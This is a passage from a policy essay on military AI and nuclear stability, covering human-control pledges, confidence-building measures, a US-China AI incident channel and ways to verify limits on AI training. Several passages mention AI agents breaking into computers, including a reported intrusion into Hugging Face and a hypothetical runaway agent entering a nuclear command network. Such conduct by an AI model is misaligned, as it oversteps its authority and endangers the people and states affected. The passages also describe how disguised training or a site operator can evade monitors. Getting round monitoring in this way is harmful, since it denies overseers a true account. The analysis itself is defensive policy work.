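Leaders have never read most raw intelligence, and human staff leave things out too. But analysts in separate offices may disagree about what matters, while several offices that use the same model may all omit the same report, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. AI could also give leaders a broader view. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, notes proposals to use it to explore more scenarios and to help governments understand a rival's motives and red lines, which could make them less likely to assume the worst. She doubts that this will happen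 while governments distrust each other so deeply.

Her main concern is that a system can work as its designers intended and still misread a rival. Russia's idea of "strategic deterrence" combines military and non-military pressure in peace and war, and she describes a Russian tradition of coercive signals and early escalation. Western governments tend to think of deterrence differently, so a system built on their assumptions might classify a Russian warning as preparation for an attack. A Russian system could make a similar mistake. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what software Russia has. Secrecy about past nuclear crises makes such errors harder to prevent, because the data would leave out many of the cases that might teach a system why leaders held back.

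Armed forces could keep analysts' judgement partly independent by having them record their own estimate before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants each answered before receiving any advice, and they kept that answer about three times out of four. A separate team could also read a random sample of the reports that the software discarded. Both checks take hours or days, and a president may have only seven minutes to decide once a missile is in the air, so the checks would have to be done beforehand.

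## Transparency: what rivals show and say

Zatsepina worried that software built on one country's assumptions might classify a rival's warning as preparation for an attack. A government could make that mistake less likely by explaining in advance what its forces can do and what its warnings mean. Whether these explanations make the government safer depends on what they disclose and whether the rival believes them.

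### Capabilities, doctrine and intentions

A state can be transparent about its capabilities, its doctrine, or its intentions. Capabilities are what its forces can do, such as how many launchers it has or how well its software finds submarines. Doctrine is the rules for using those forces, including who may order a launch and on what evidence. Intentions are what the government wants and plans to do next. A rival might believe a state's published missile count but doubt its promise never to use the missiles first and its assurance during a crisis that no attack is coming.

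Transparency differs from verification, which means checking whether a party keeps an agreed limit. A state can show visitors an air base even if it hasn't agreed to limit anything. Inspectors can also confirm that a state is keeping a limit on launchers without learning anything about the crews' orders.

In a crisis, leaders most want to know a rival's intentions, which can change within hours. Capabilities used to be easier to show than intentions because missiles and ships take years to build. But software can change overnight, so an honest statement about an AI system may be out of date before the rival has finished studying it.

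### When openness calms a rival and when it alarms one

A state that shows it can retaliate after any attack gives its rival less reason to fear a hasty launch, because the state doesn't need to launch quickly. Disclosing an ability to track the rival's forces has the opposite effect. If a navy announced that it could follow a rival's missile submarines, the rival would learn that its second-strike capability was in doubt. In peacetime, the rival could respond by building quieter submarines, and the navy would lose its advantage.

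Navies therefore have good reason to keep such abilities secret. Secrecy keeps the rival from fearing a specific threat, but it also leaves the rival with no reason to fix its own weakness, which it may discover only during a crisis.

Openness about who controls a launch reassures a rival that fears a machine might fire by mistake, but it may also show an attacker which leaders to kill. Suppose an attacker would lose 90 if its victim retaliated and 10 if it did not, with d = 100 as before. If an automatic system makes retaliation 95 per cent certain, c is 86 and the first-strike threshold is 0.86. If only a few leaders can order retaliation, and the attacker sees a 40 per cent chance of killing them all first, c is 58 and the threshold falls to 0.58.

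These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Horowitz expects states with less secure forces to be less willing to promise human control. A state could make that promise more safely if it also showed that several people in different places can order a launch, though each of them adds some risk of a mistaken one.

### A small, hidden arsenal

Openness does the most harm to a state that has few nuclear weapons and protects them by hiding them. In the earlier table, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher had a 36 per cent chance of destroying all 20. If the attacker thinks the state is equally likely to have 20 or 60 launchers, it will estimate its chance of destroying them all at about 20 per cent. Publishing the true number would raise that estimate to 36 per cent if the state has 20 launchers and lower it to about 5 per cent if it has 60.

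The better-armed state therefore has a reason to disclose how many launchers it has, and an attacker may take silence as a sign of weakness. Silence is an unreliable sign, though, because a state with 60 launchers also has a reason to keep the number secret. An attacker that knows the total knows when it has found them all.

Secrecy also has a drawback, since rivals that don't know the size of an arsenal will plan for a large one. China did not announce the 300 or so silos that independent analysts found in 2021, and other governments had to guess how many would hold missiles. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China says the other two must make substantial cuts before it accepts limits.

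A state that relies on hidden mobile launchers risks little by explaining its doctrine, saying who holds launch authority, and giving notice of missile tests. It should not reveal where its launchers are, how it hides them, or how orders reach them. Those facts would best convince a rival that the force would survive an attack, but they would also help the rival destroy it. I see no way around this for mobile launchers, whereas a navy can at least show a submarine in port and then hide it at sea.

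By improving surveillance, AI may expose some of a state's launchers whether or not the state wants to reveal them. A rival that finds 15 might not know whether it has found all of them or only a quarter, and the owner might not know how many the rival has found.

### Why rivals discount statements

A statement should change a rival's mind only if a state with something to hide would be less likely to make it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is automating nuclear launch. It expects 95 per cent of states that are not automating launch to sign a pledge to keep humans in control, and 80 per cent of states that are. If the rival signs, the estimate falls only to 27 per cent. If the rival refuses, the estimate rises to 63 per cent, so refusing a pledge that is easy to make can reveal more than signing it.

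A costly signal is an action that is harder for a bluffing state to take than for a sincere one. Suppose 60 per cent of states that want human control would keep crews and watch officers at every stage of a launch, while only 10 per cent of states that are automating would do so. A government that saw a rival keep these people in place would lower its estimate of the chance that the rival was automating from 30 per cent to 7 per cent. A military parade, however expensive, costs a peaceful government as much as an aggressive one, so it does not help observers tell them apart.

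A state that signals restraint can give something up immediately or risk a loss later. An air force that buys a crewed bomber gives up the longer flights an uncrewed one could make. A leader who promises parliament and allies that no machine will control a launch loses nothing that day, but may lose their trust if the promise turns out to be false.

The most convincing signals are easiest for the safest states to send. Giving up launch on warning would be much riskier for a country that relies on silos than for one with submarines that nobody can find. A frightened state may therefore be sincere but unable to safely take the step that would prove it.

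### The pledges of human control

A state could easily make the main public commitments on AI and nuclear weapons without intending to keep them. The wording of these commitments also differs more than the common label "human in the loop" suggests.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and how much a person must do |
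| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, targeting and advice |
| UN General Assembly, late 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those with AI | How states should comply; the resolution is not legally binding |
| India, October 2026 | The principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Everything that shapes the decision |
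| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as described by an American official | Human involvement in military decisions, and no autonomy for AI in "major military actions" | What counts as major; nuclear weapons are not mentioned |

The 2022 commitment comes from a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In the American version, in that year's Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promises to keep a person involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend the pledge beyond the launch order to early warning and intelligence. However, an officer who glances at a machine's alert and passes it on is still involved, and a president who sees only reports selected by software would arguably satisfy the pledge too.

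The understanding between Biden and Xi was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was important because China took part, and China has had more reason than most nuclear powers to keep automation available. But the statement came from two leaders, and Biden left office two months later. It also set up no procedure for carrying it out.

Russia is not on Horowitz's list of nuclear powers that have ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions. It also voted against the General Assembly's resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

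The vote reveals little about Russia's plans, though, because a state could have other good reasons to oppose the resolution. The United States, Britain and France also voted against it, as did North Korea and Israel, so six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it. China did not vote against it. The three Western powers had already promised human control, so they can't have objected to the principle. They may have disliked the resolution's scope, since it covers whole command systems, or its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

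The NPT has added nothing since. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, so members agreed on no joint text that could have included a pledge. India, which is outside the treaty, endorsed human control at the United Nations in October, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026).

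Trump and Xi went further in one respect when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". He added that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That principle would cover the conventional war that might precede a nuclear one.

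VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, however, that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account was also more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. If the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they will have no common text to consult.

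Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless it is defined which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Kimball similarly criticizes all the human-control pledges for lacking agreed definitions and accountability, and says the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice. He wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks. Such reports would be more informative than another pledge, because a government that lied in detail would have more chances to contradict itself.

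Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, so rivals can infer little from it about each other's intentions. The dialogue could still be a useful place to ask Russia what role it gives AI in nuclear command.

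### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step meant to keep rivals from misreading each other. Horowitz cites the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, who identified the most common elements as sharing information, admitting observers, setting rules for military operations, and limiting readiness. These measures suit rivals that distrust each other but would both lose from an accidental war.

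The broadest one for AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and some sixty countries have endorsed. Its measures include testing military AI, training the people who use it, and being able to switch off systems that do not behave as intended. It is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. The February text included a commitment to human control of nuclear decisions, but the version opened for endorsement that November did not. The declaration may improve how American partners use military AI, but it does little to reassure the states that threaten each other with nuclear weapons.

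Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notifications and shared information to keep the two navies from misunderstanding each other's ships and movements. He thinks the earlier agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The new one would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems they have deployed, and might build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

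With software, an accident is hard to prove. The captain of a crewed ship can explain what went wrong in a collision, but a drone's owner may not know, and an attacker could also blame the program. If a state had announced beforehand that its drones in the area steer themselves, its explanation after a collision would be easier to believe, because it made the claim before it needed an excuse. In Johnson's flash war, which begins when a patrol boat strikes an uncrewed Chinese vessel, such notice might have slowed the escalation in the first hour.

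A state could also misuse the agreement by sending drones on provocative routes to test its rival's reactions and calling each encounter a malfunction. Horowitz adds that outsiders could never be certain how autonomous a system is, and that the agreement would work best in peacetime.

He also sees a more general obstacle. Useful disclosures might reveal a system's capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and so more effective in war. A better method for catching false alarms, for example, might also help a rival reject decoys when it searches for missile launchers. The easiest measures would improve only safety. He compares them to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but nobody has yet worked out what the AI equivalent would be.

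Governments have been more willing to fund discussion than to accept rules. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI and security in 2026, funded by all five major nuclear powers, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). A month after the centre announced a forum on military AI, a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended with a promise of more talks. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed regulation.

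### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps. It also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

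Before the November summit, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before Trump and Xi met, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

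Most experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

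The channel could matter for nuclear stability if a runaway AI agent got into a military network. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of an American attack at 10 per cent, and then find American code in a network that carries nuclear orders. If such an intrusion is three times as likely when an attack is coming as when none is, their estimate rises to 25 per cent. The United States then explains that one of its agents escaped. If a government planning an attack would say the same perhaps 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent one always would, the estimate falls only to 23 per cent.

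An alert that arrives before China finds the code would be far more persuasive, because an attacker would rarely draw attention to its own intrusion. If 10 per cent of attackers would send such an alert, compared with half of innocent governments, the estimate after China finds the code would be about 6 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but they suggest that the channel's value depends heavily on how soon each side is willing to use it.

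Both sides have reasons to delay reporting a loss of control, since an early report admits the failure to a rival and may reveal what the system could do. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its longevity would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. After the September summit, Trump said of the American lead in AI, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." An American official who discovers a runaway agent on a Chinese network would have to decide within minutes whether that rules out telling China about the agent, which is what China most needs to know.

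## Verification: what can be checked

If the United States told China that a runaway agent had entered a Chinese network by accident, China would have little besides its own technicians' findings to test the claim. Verification gives a rival its own evidence. Washington and Moscow limited their strategic nuclear weapons by treaty from 1972 until February 2026, and they learned much about what an outsider can check.

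### How the nuclear limits worked

The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. Negotiators added the limit on total launchers because a state with many spare launchers could quickly expand its deployed force. Each side used four kinds of evidence to check the other's numbers.

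| Method | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Silos, submarines in port, bombers on airfields |
| Data exchanges, twice a year | How many weapons the other side declared, and where |
| Notifications | Movements and changes between exchanges |
| Short-notice inspections, 18 a year | Whether the declarations were true |

The methods depended on each other. Satellite images can show how many silos there are, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside each one. Inspectors could check the warhead count at a base they chose at short notice, so a false declaration about any base was risky.

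Putin stopped inspections under New START in 2023, and some observers then called it a "zombie" treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by doing the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. But without inspections they had to rely on intelligence, and for 2024 they could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number.

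When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries lost its legal limits and the right to resume inspections, but they had already lost most of the information it provided. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification, and neither president had approved a replacement by the deadline.

Both countries can now add warheads to their existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Doubling the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles would probably take years. A rival that knows these times can roughly estimate how much warning it would get. It is also useful to ask how much warning a rival would get if a country broke a limit on AI.

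### Too little inspection and too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections that could ease fears of cheating would also give a rival useful military information. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or building better weapons, than keep the deal. If the least inspection that deters cheating already reveals too much, no deal is possible.

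Suppose, with invented figures, that a state gains 40 if it cheats undetected and loses 60 if its rival catches it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 40 per cent, since 0.6 × 40 = 0.4 × 60. The rival's satellites would catch it only 20 per cent of the time, so inspectors have to raise the chance to 40 per cent. But inspectors who visit missile bases also learn how crews hide their launchers, which lowers c, the harm the rival expects if it strikes first. Before any inspections, c = 90 and d = 100, so the rival's first-strike threshold, c/d, is 0.9. The inspected state will not accept a threshold below 0.6.

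| Chance of detecting cheating | Rival's threshold if inspectors learn a little | Rival's threshold if inspectors learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (satellites only) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40 per cent | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 50 per cent | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If inspectors learn only a little, any chance of detection between 40 and 50 per cent is acceptable to both sides. If they learn a lot, the threshold has already fallen to 0.5 at the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, so the two sides cannot agree. If the gain from undetected cheating were only 10, a detection chance of about 14 per cent would deter it, and satellites could provide that without inspectors.

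Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in the period between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies could easily see it. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

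The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on continuous access to one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Inspectors also had a radiation detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25 by its neutron emissions (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

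The problem had no such solution in Iraq. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as proof that he was hiding weapons. A state may therefore refuse inspection to protect other secrets, even if it is not committing a violation.

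The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also claim that inspectors would steal secrets. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own armed forces had objected to inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The explanation of one case is open to dispute. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the missile talks of the early 1970s, whereas Vaynman's later work with Volpe gives more credit to changes in the rockets themselves.

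### Three limits on military AI

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between the two conditions to be worst when a capability is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites, similar to civilian equipment, or close to other secrets. The table applies these criteria to four possible limits on AI. The times in the last column are rough judgements, since no state has tried any of these limits with inspectors.

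| Limit | What a rival could observe | What cheating would look like | How fast a state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in launch decisions | Crews, exercises, published procedures | Officers stay at their posts while software makes the choice | Hours, if the software is ready |
| No autonomous nuclear delivery vehicles | Large vehicles, their bases and tests | Hidden vehicles, or nuclear warheads on conventional drones | Years to build a new type; perhaps weeks to convert an existing one |
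| No AI tracking of submarines or mobile missiles | Drones and sensors near bases, but not what the software looks for | A model built to find ships or trucks learns to find launchers | Hours, if the sensors are in place |
| No large-scale AI training | Big data centres, chip sales, electricity use | A secret site, or a false description of the work at a declared one | A day to expel inspectors, then days to months of training |

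A ban on AI in launch decisions would be the hardest to verify safely. Inspectors would have to see how warnings reach leaders and how orders reach the weapons, which is what an attacker would need to know to cut off both. Even full access might not prove compliance. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, while researchers cannot yet examine an AI model and show conclusively what it will do.

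States have fairly little temptation to break this ban, though, because leaders want to keep control of the launch decision and a secret automated launch system deters nobody. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a limit that a state has little wish to break needs little monitoring. Unverified pledges of human control may therefore be worth more for the launch order than for warning and targeting, where AI offers a real military advantage. A government might still be tempted to break the ban if it fears a decapitation strike and wants to be sure of retaliating, whether or not the threat deters anyone.

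Delivery vehicles are easier to check because they are physical objects. New START counted only long-range ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, so it did not cover nuclear-armed underwater vehicles such as Russia's Poseidon. States could ban these vehicles entirely, as the INF Treaty banned a class of missile, and monitor the ports, the test ranges and the submarines that carry the vehicles. They might use radiation detectors to confirm that drones declared as conventional carry no nuclear warhead, although a navy would have to let inspectors get close to the drones. A rule that allowed the vehicles but required a person to control them would be much harder to check, because compliance would depend on the software.

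AI tracking has almost every feature that Coe and Vaynman think makes a capability hard to inspect. The gain from cheating is also large. The software can run in any data centre, using images that the state collects for other purposes. An inspector who examined the software might learn which of their own country's submarines the other state had already found. A limit on behaviour, such as keeping drones away from submarine bases, would restrict only the data the software receives. A similar limit would not work for satellites, because they pass over every missile base.

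### Large-scale training

Researchers have done far more technical work on checking AI training, which requires thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how auditors could calculate how much computing a cloud customer has used by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the running time and the number of chips. The table applies this formula to the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assumes that training uses 40 per cent of that speed. The table's three limits come from proposals for international agreements.

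| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

The table shows the smallest hidden site that could break each limit, and a site's size largely determines whether a rival can find it. Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. To break a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a violator would therefore have to hide a very large site or wait for years, but it could pass 10²⁴ in a month with a site that satellites might well miss.

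Inspectors could also track AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, under an agreement, they could follow new chips from the factory onwards, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

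*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, which could work even if a state spread training over many small sites. It also suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

At declared sites, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training from everyday use of a finished model and from work unrelated to AI with 97 per cent accuracy. They also altered training to look like everyday use. A detector prepared for such disguises still caught most of the disguised training, and the alterations slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

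This result is promising but comes from a single chip. In a hall of 10,000 chips, a 3 per cent error rate would misclassify about 300 in each round of readings, so inspectors would have to repeat the measurements before accusing anyone. They would also need physical access and probably a permanent presence.

A power meter outside the building is less intrusive but reveals less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses what a trusted meter can establish when the operator controls the machines. The meter records only total power, and the operator decides how efficiently the chips run and how to divide them between declared and secret work. The analysis has to assume the declared work took place, which the meter can't confirm.

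Other methods could fill that gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that sets the limit at 10²⁴, would have inspectors rerun some declared work to check that the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that takes a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. Chips could also certify facts about a training run without revealing the model or its data, much as the INF sensor identified a missile without revealing its design. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this needs more research before regulators could rely on it.

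These methods suit training because it lasts long enough to give inspectors time to look for violations, and because most data centres hold commercial secrets rather than nuclear ones. Catching a violation after the run ends achieves much less, because a state can copy the finished model to a drive and hide it, whereas an extra missile can be dismantled. The limit would also need regular revision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms keep increasing what a small amount of computing can do, and that a state could split a large run among several centres that look harmless.

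A training limit would also do little about the most direct nuclear danger, which is that a state gets better at tracking its rival's missile launchers. Software that recognizes launchers might need far less computing than a leading language model, so a state could improve its tracking without breaking the limit. The limit would mainly ease the fear that a rival is about to make a decisive breakthrough.

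### AI as a monitoring tool

AI could also help states check compliance with nuclear and AI limits from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which searches satellite pictures for data centres. In a test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This is one open-source project tested on a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. A wider search would also produce many false leads. If software examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, analysts would have 10,000 of them to check.

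The Federation of American Scientists sees no prospect of American, Russian or Chinese inspectors visiting each other's bases soon. It describes a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", in which states would use government and commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers. Software that sorts the images could make such counts faster and more frequent. But the proposal includes mobile launchers, and a state that can locate all of them for a count is much closer to being able to destroy them.

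Coe and Vaynman list better sensors among the factors that should make arms control easier, because sensors reduce the need for inspectors. This seems right for silos and data centres. But for mobile missiles, the same sensors could make a rival more willing to strike first, even if no inspector enters the country. States could reduce this danger by displaying their launchers at known bases on agreed dates and then dispersing them, so that a rival could count them accurately without tracking them continuously. This would still depend on the rival choosing not to watch the launchers between those dates, which would be hard to verify.

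AI could handle less sensitive tasks inside monitored sites, such as screening surveillance footage. The draft treaty notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections. Software could search the footage for unusual activity and send only the flagged clips to a person. However, both governments would have to trust the software, and a site operator who knew what it ignored could evade it. Having people review a random sample of the unflagged footage would make evasion harder.

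### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that negotiators who treat AI as a weapon to count and cap are making a category error. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and nothing an inspector could count would change. They say that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (They disclose in a footnote that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.)

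Their other arguments are political. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would hold the United States to it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and the poor Soviet and Russian record of complying with agreements. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing.

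The technical claim is right about software, so a ban on AI tracking looks unworkable, but it is too broad about hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements show that computing time leaves physical traces, and inspectors can find a large data centre and count its chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on the same physical facts, because the United States cannot deny China chips without knowing where they go. They acknowledge that some chips get past current export controls, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted chips. Smuggling on that scale would weaken a treaty, but it also weakens unilateral controls.

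*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues nearly the opposite for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. It argues that a state project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked before under these conditions. This might hold for a dedicated government programme, but it is less convincing if private companies reach superintelligence by improving the products they already sell, since their training runs would look like ordinary business until late in the process.

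Russia broke its New START obligations to allow inspections and share data, but American officials believed that it largely kept to the treaty's numerical limits. Any cheating was too small to matter much militarily. Governments can also reach a deal while seeking an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration sought both stability and advantage when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But both governments must want an agreement, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* casts doubt on whether the United States and Russia do.

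Nuclear history also suggests that a country that is behind may reject an agreement that locks in its rival's lead. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. While China trails in chips, it could likewise see a limit on AI training as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and it has even more reason to resent a policy of denial.

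Fujimoto and Benz accept much of the pessimism about verification. They think it may be too early for formal limits on AI, and want AI researchers to develop better verification methods while governments begin with confidence-building measures. But there may be little time to set up methods that rely on tracking chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over the key inputs will last five to ten years. Once factories elsewhere can make advanced chips, verifying a treaty would mean monitoring many more places.

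## Motives, the number of rivals and private actors

Dodge and Hochberg's case against arms control depends on China's motives as well as what inspectors can count. If China mainly wants to be safe, American efforts to race ahead and deny it chips may frighten it into arming faster, but if it wants to take Taiwan and lead Asia, it may see American restraint as an opportunity. The security dilemma in its pure form arises between rivals that both mainly want safety, and many nuclear rivalries don't fit that description well.

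### Insecure, greedy and mixed states

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, gives two reasons why a state might compete. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than safety, such as nationalism, status or its leaders' ambitions. An insecure state may also arm or seize territory, but because it fears attack. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser defended the word "greedy" because "expansionist" and "aggressive" could describe either kind of state. He calls a state that is both greedy and insecure "mixed". Russia may be one, if it invaded Ukraine both because it believed Ukraine should be part of Russia and because it felt threatened by NATO's expansion.

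The usual advice is to deter a greedy state and reassure an insecure one. Suppose a navy is deciding whether to withdraw the AI-guided drones that follow a rival's missile submarines. The table gives invented probabilities that the rival starts a war in the next crisis.

| Type of rival | Navy keeps the drones | Navy withdraws them |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 10 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Greedy | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
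| Mixed | 15 per cent | 15 per cent |

Withdrawal calms an insecure rival, which no longer fears losing its submarines, but tempts a greedy one, which can attack a neighbour with less fear of the consequences. If the rival is either insecure or greedy, but not both, withdrawal is safer when the chance that it is greedy is below about 35 per cent. If it is both, the two effects cancel out and neither choice is good. Glaser thinks NATO may have created both problems with Ukraine, because the prospect of membership could alarm Russia while the lack of membership left Ukraine exposed.

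Some measures avoid this trade-off. A state that makes its submarines harder to find deters a greedy rival without threatening an insecure one. But Glaser warns that even purely defensive weapons in Taiwan would look threatening to China, because they would make the island harder to coerce and might encourage it to declare independence. In his view, Taiwan is a dispute over the political status quo, and a security dilemma makes that dispute worse.

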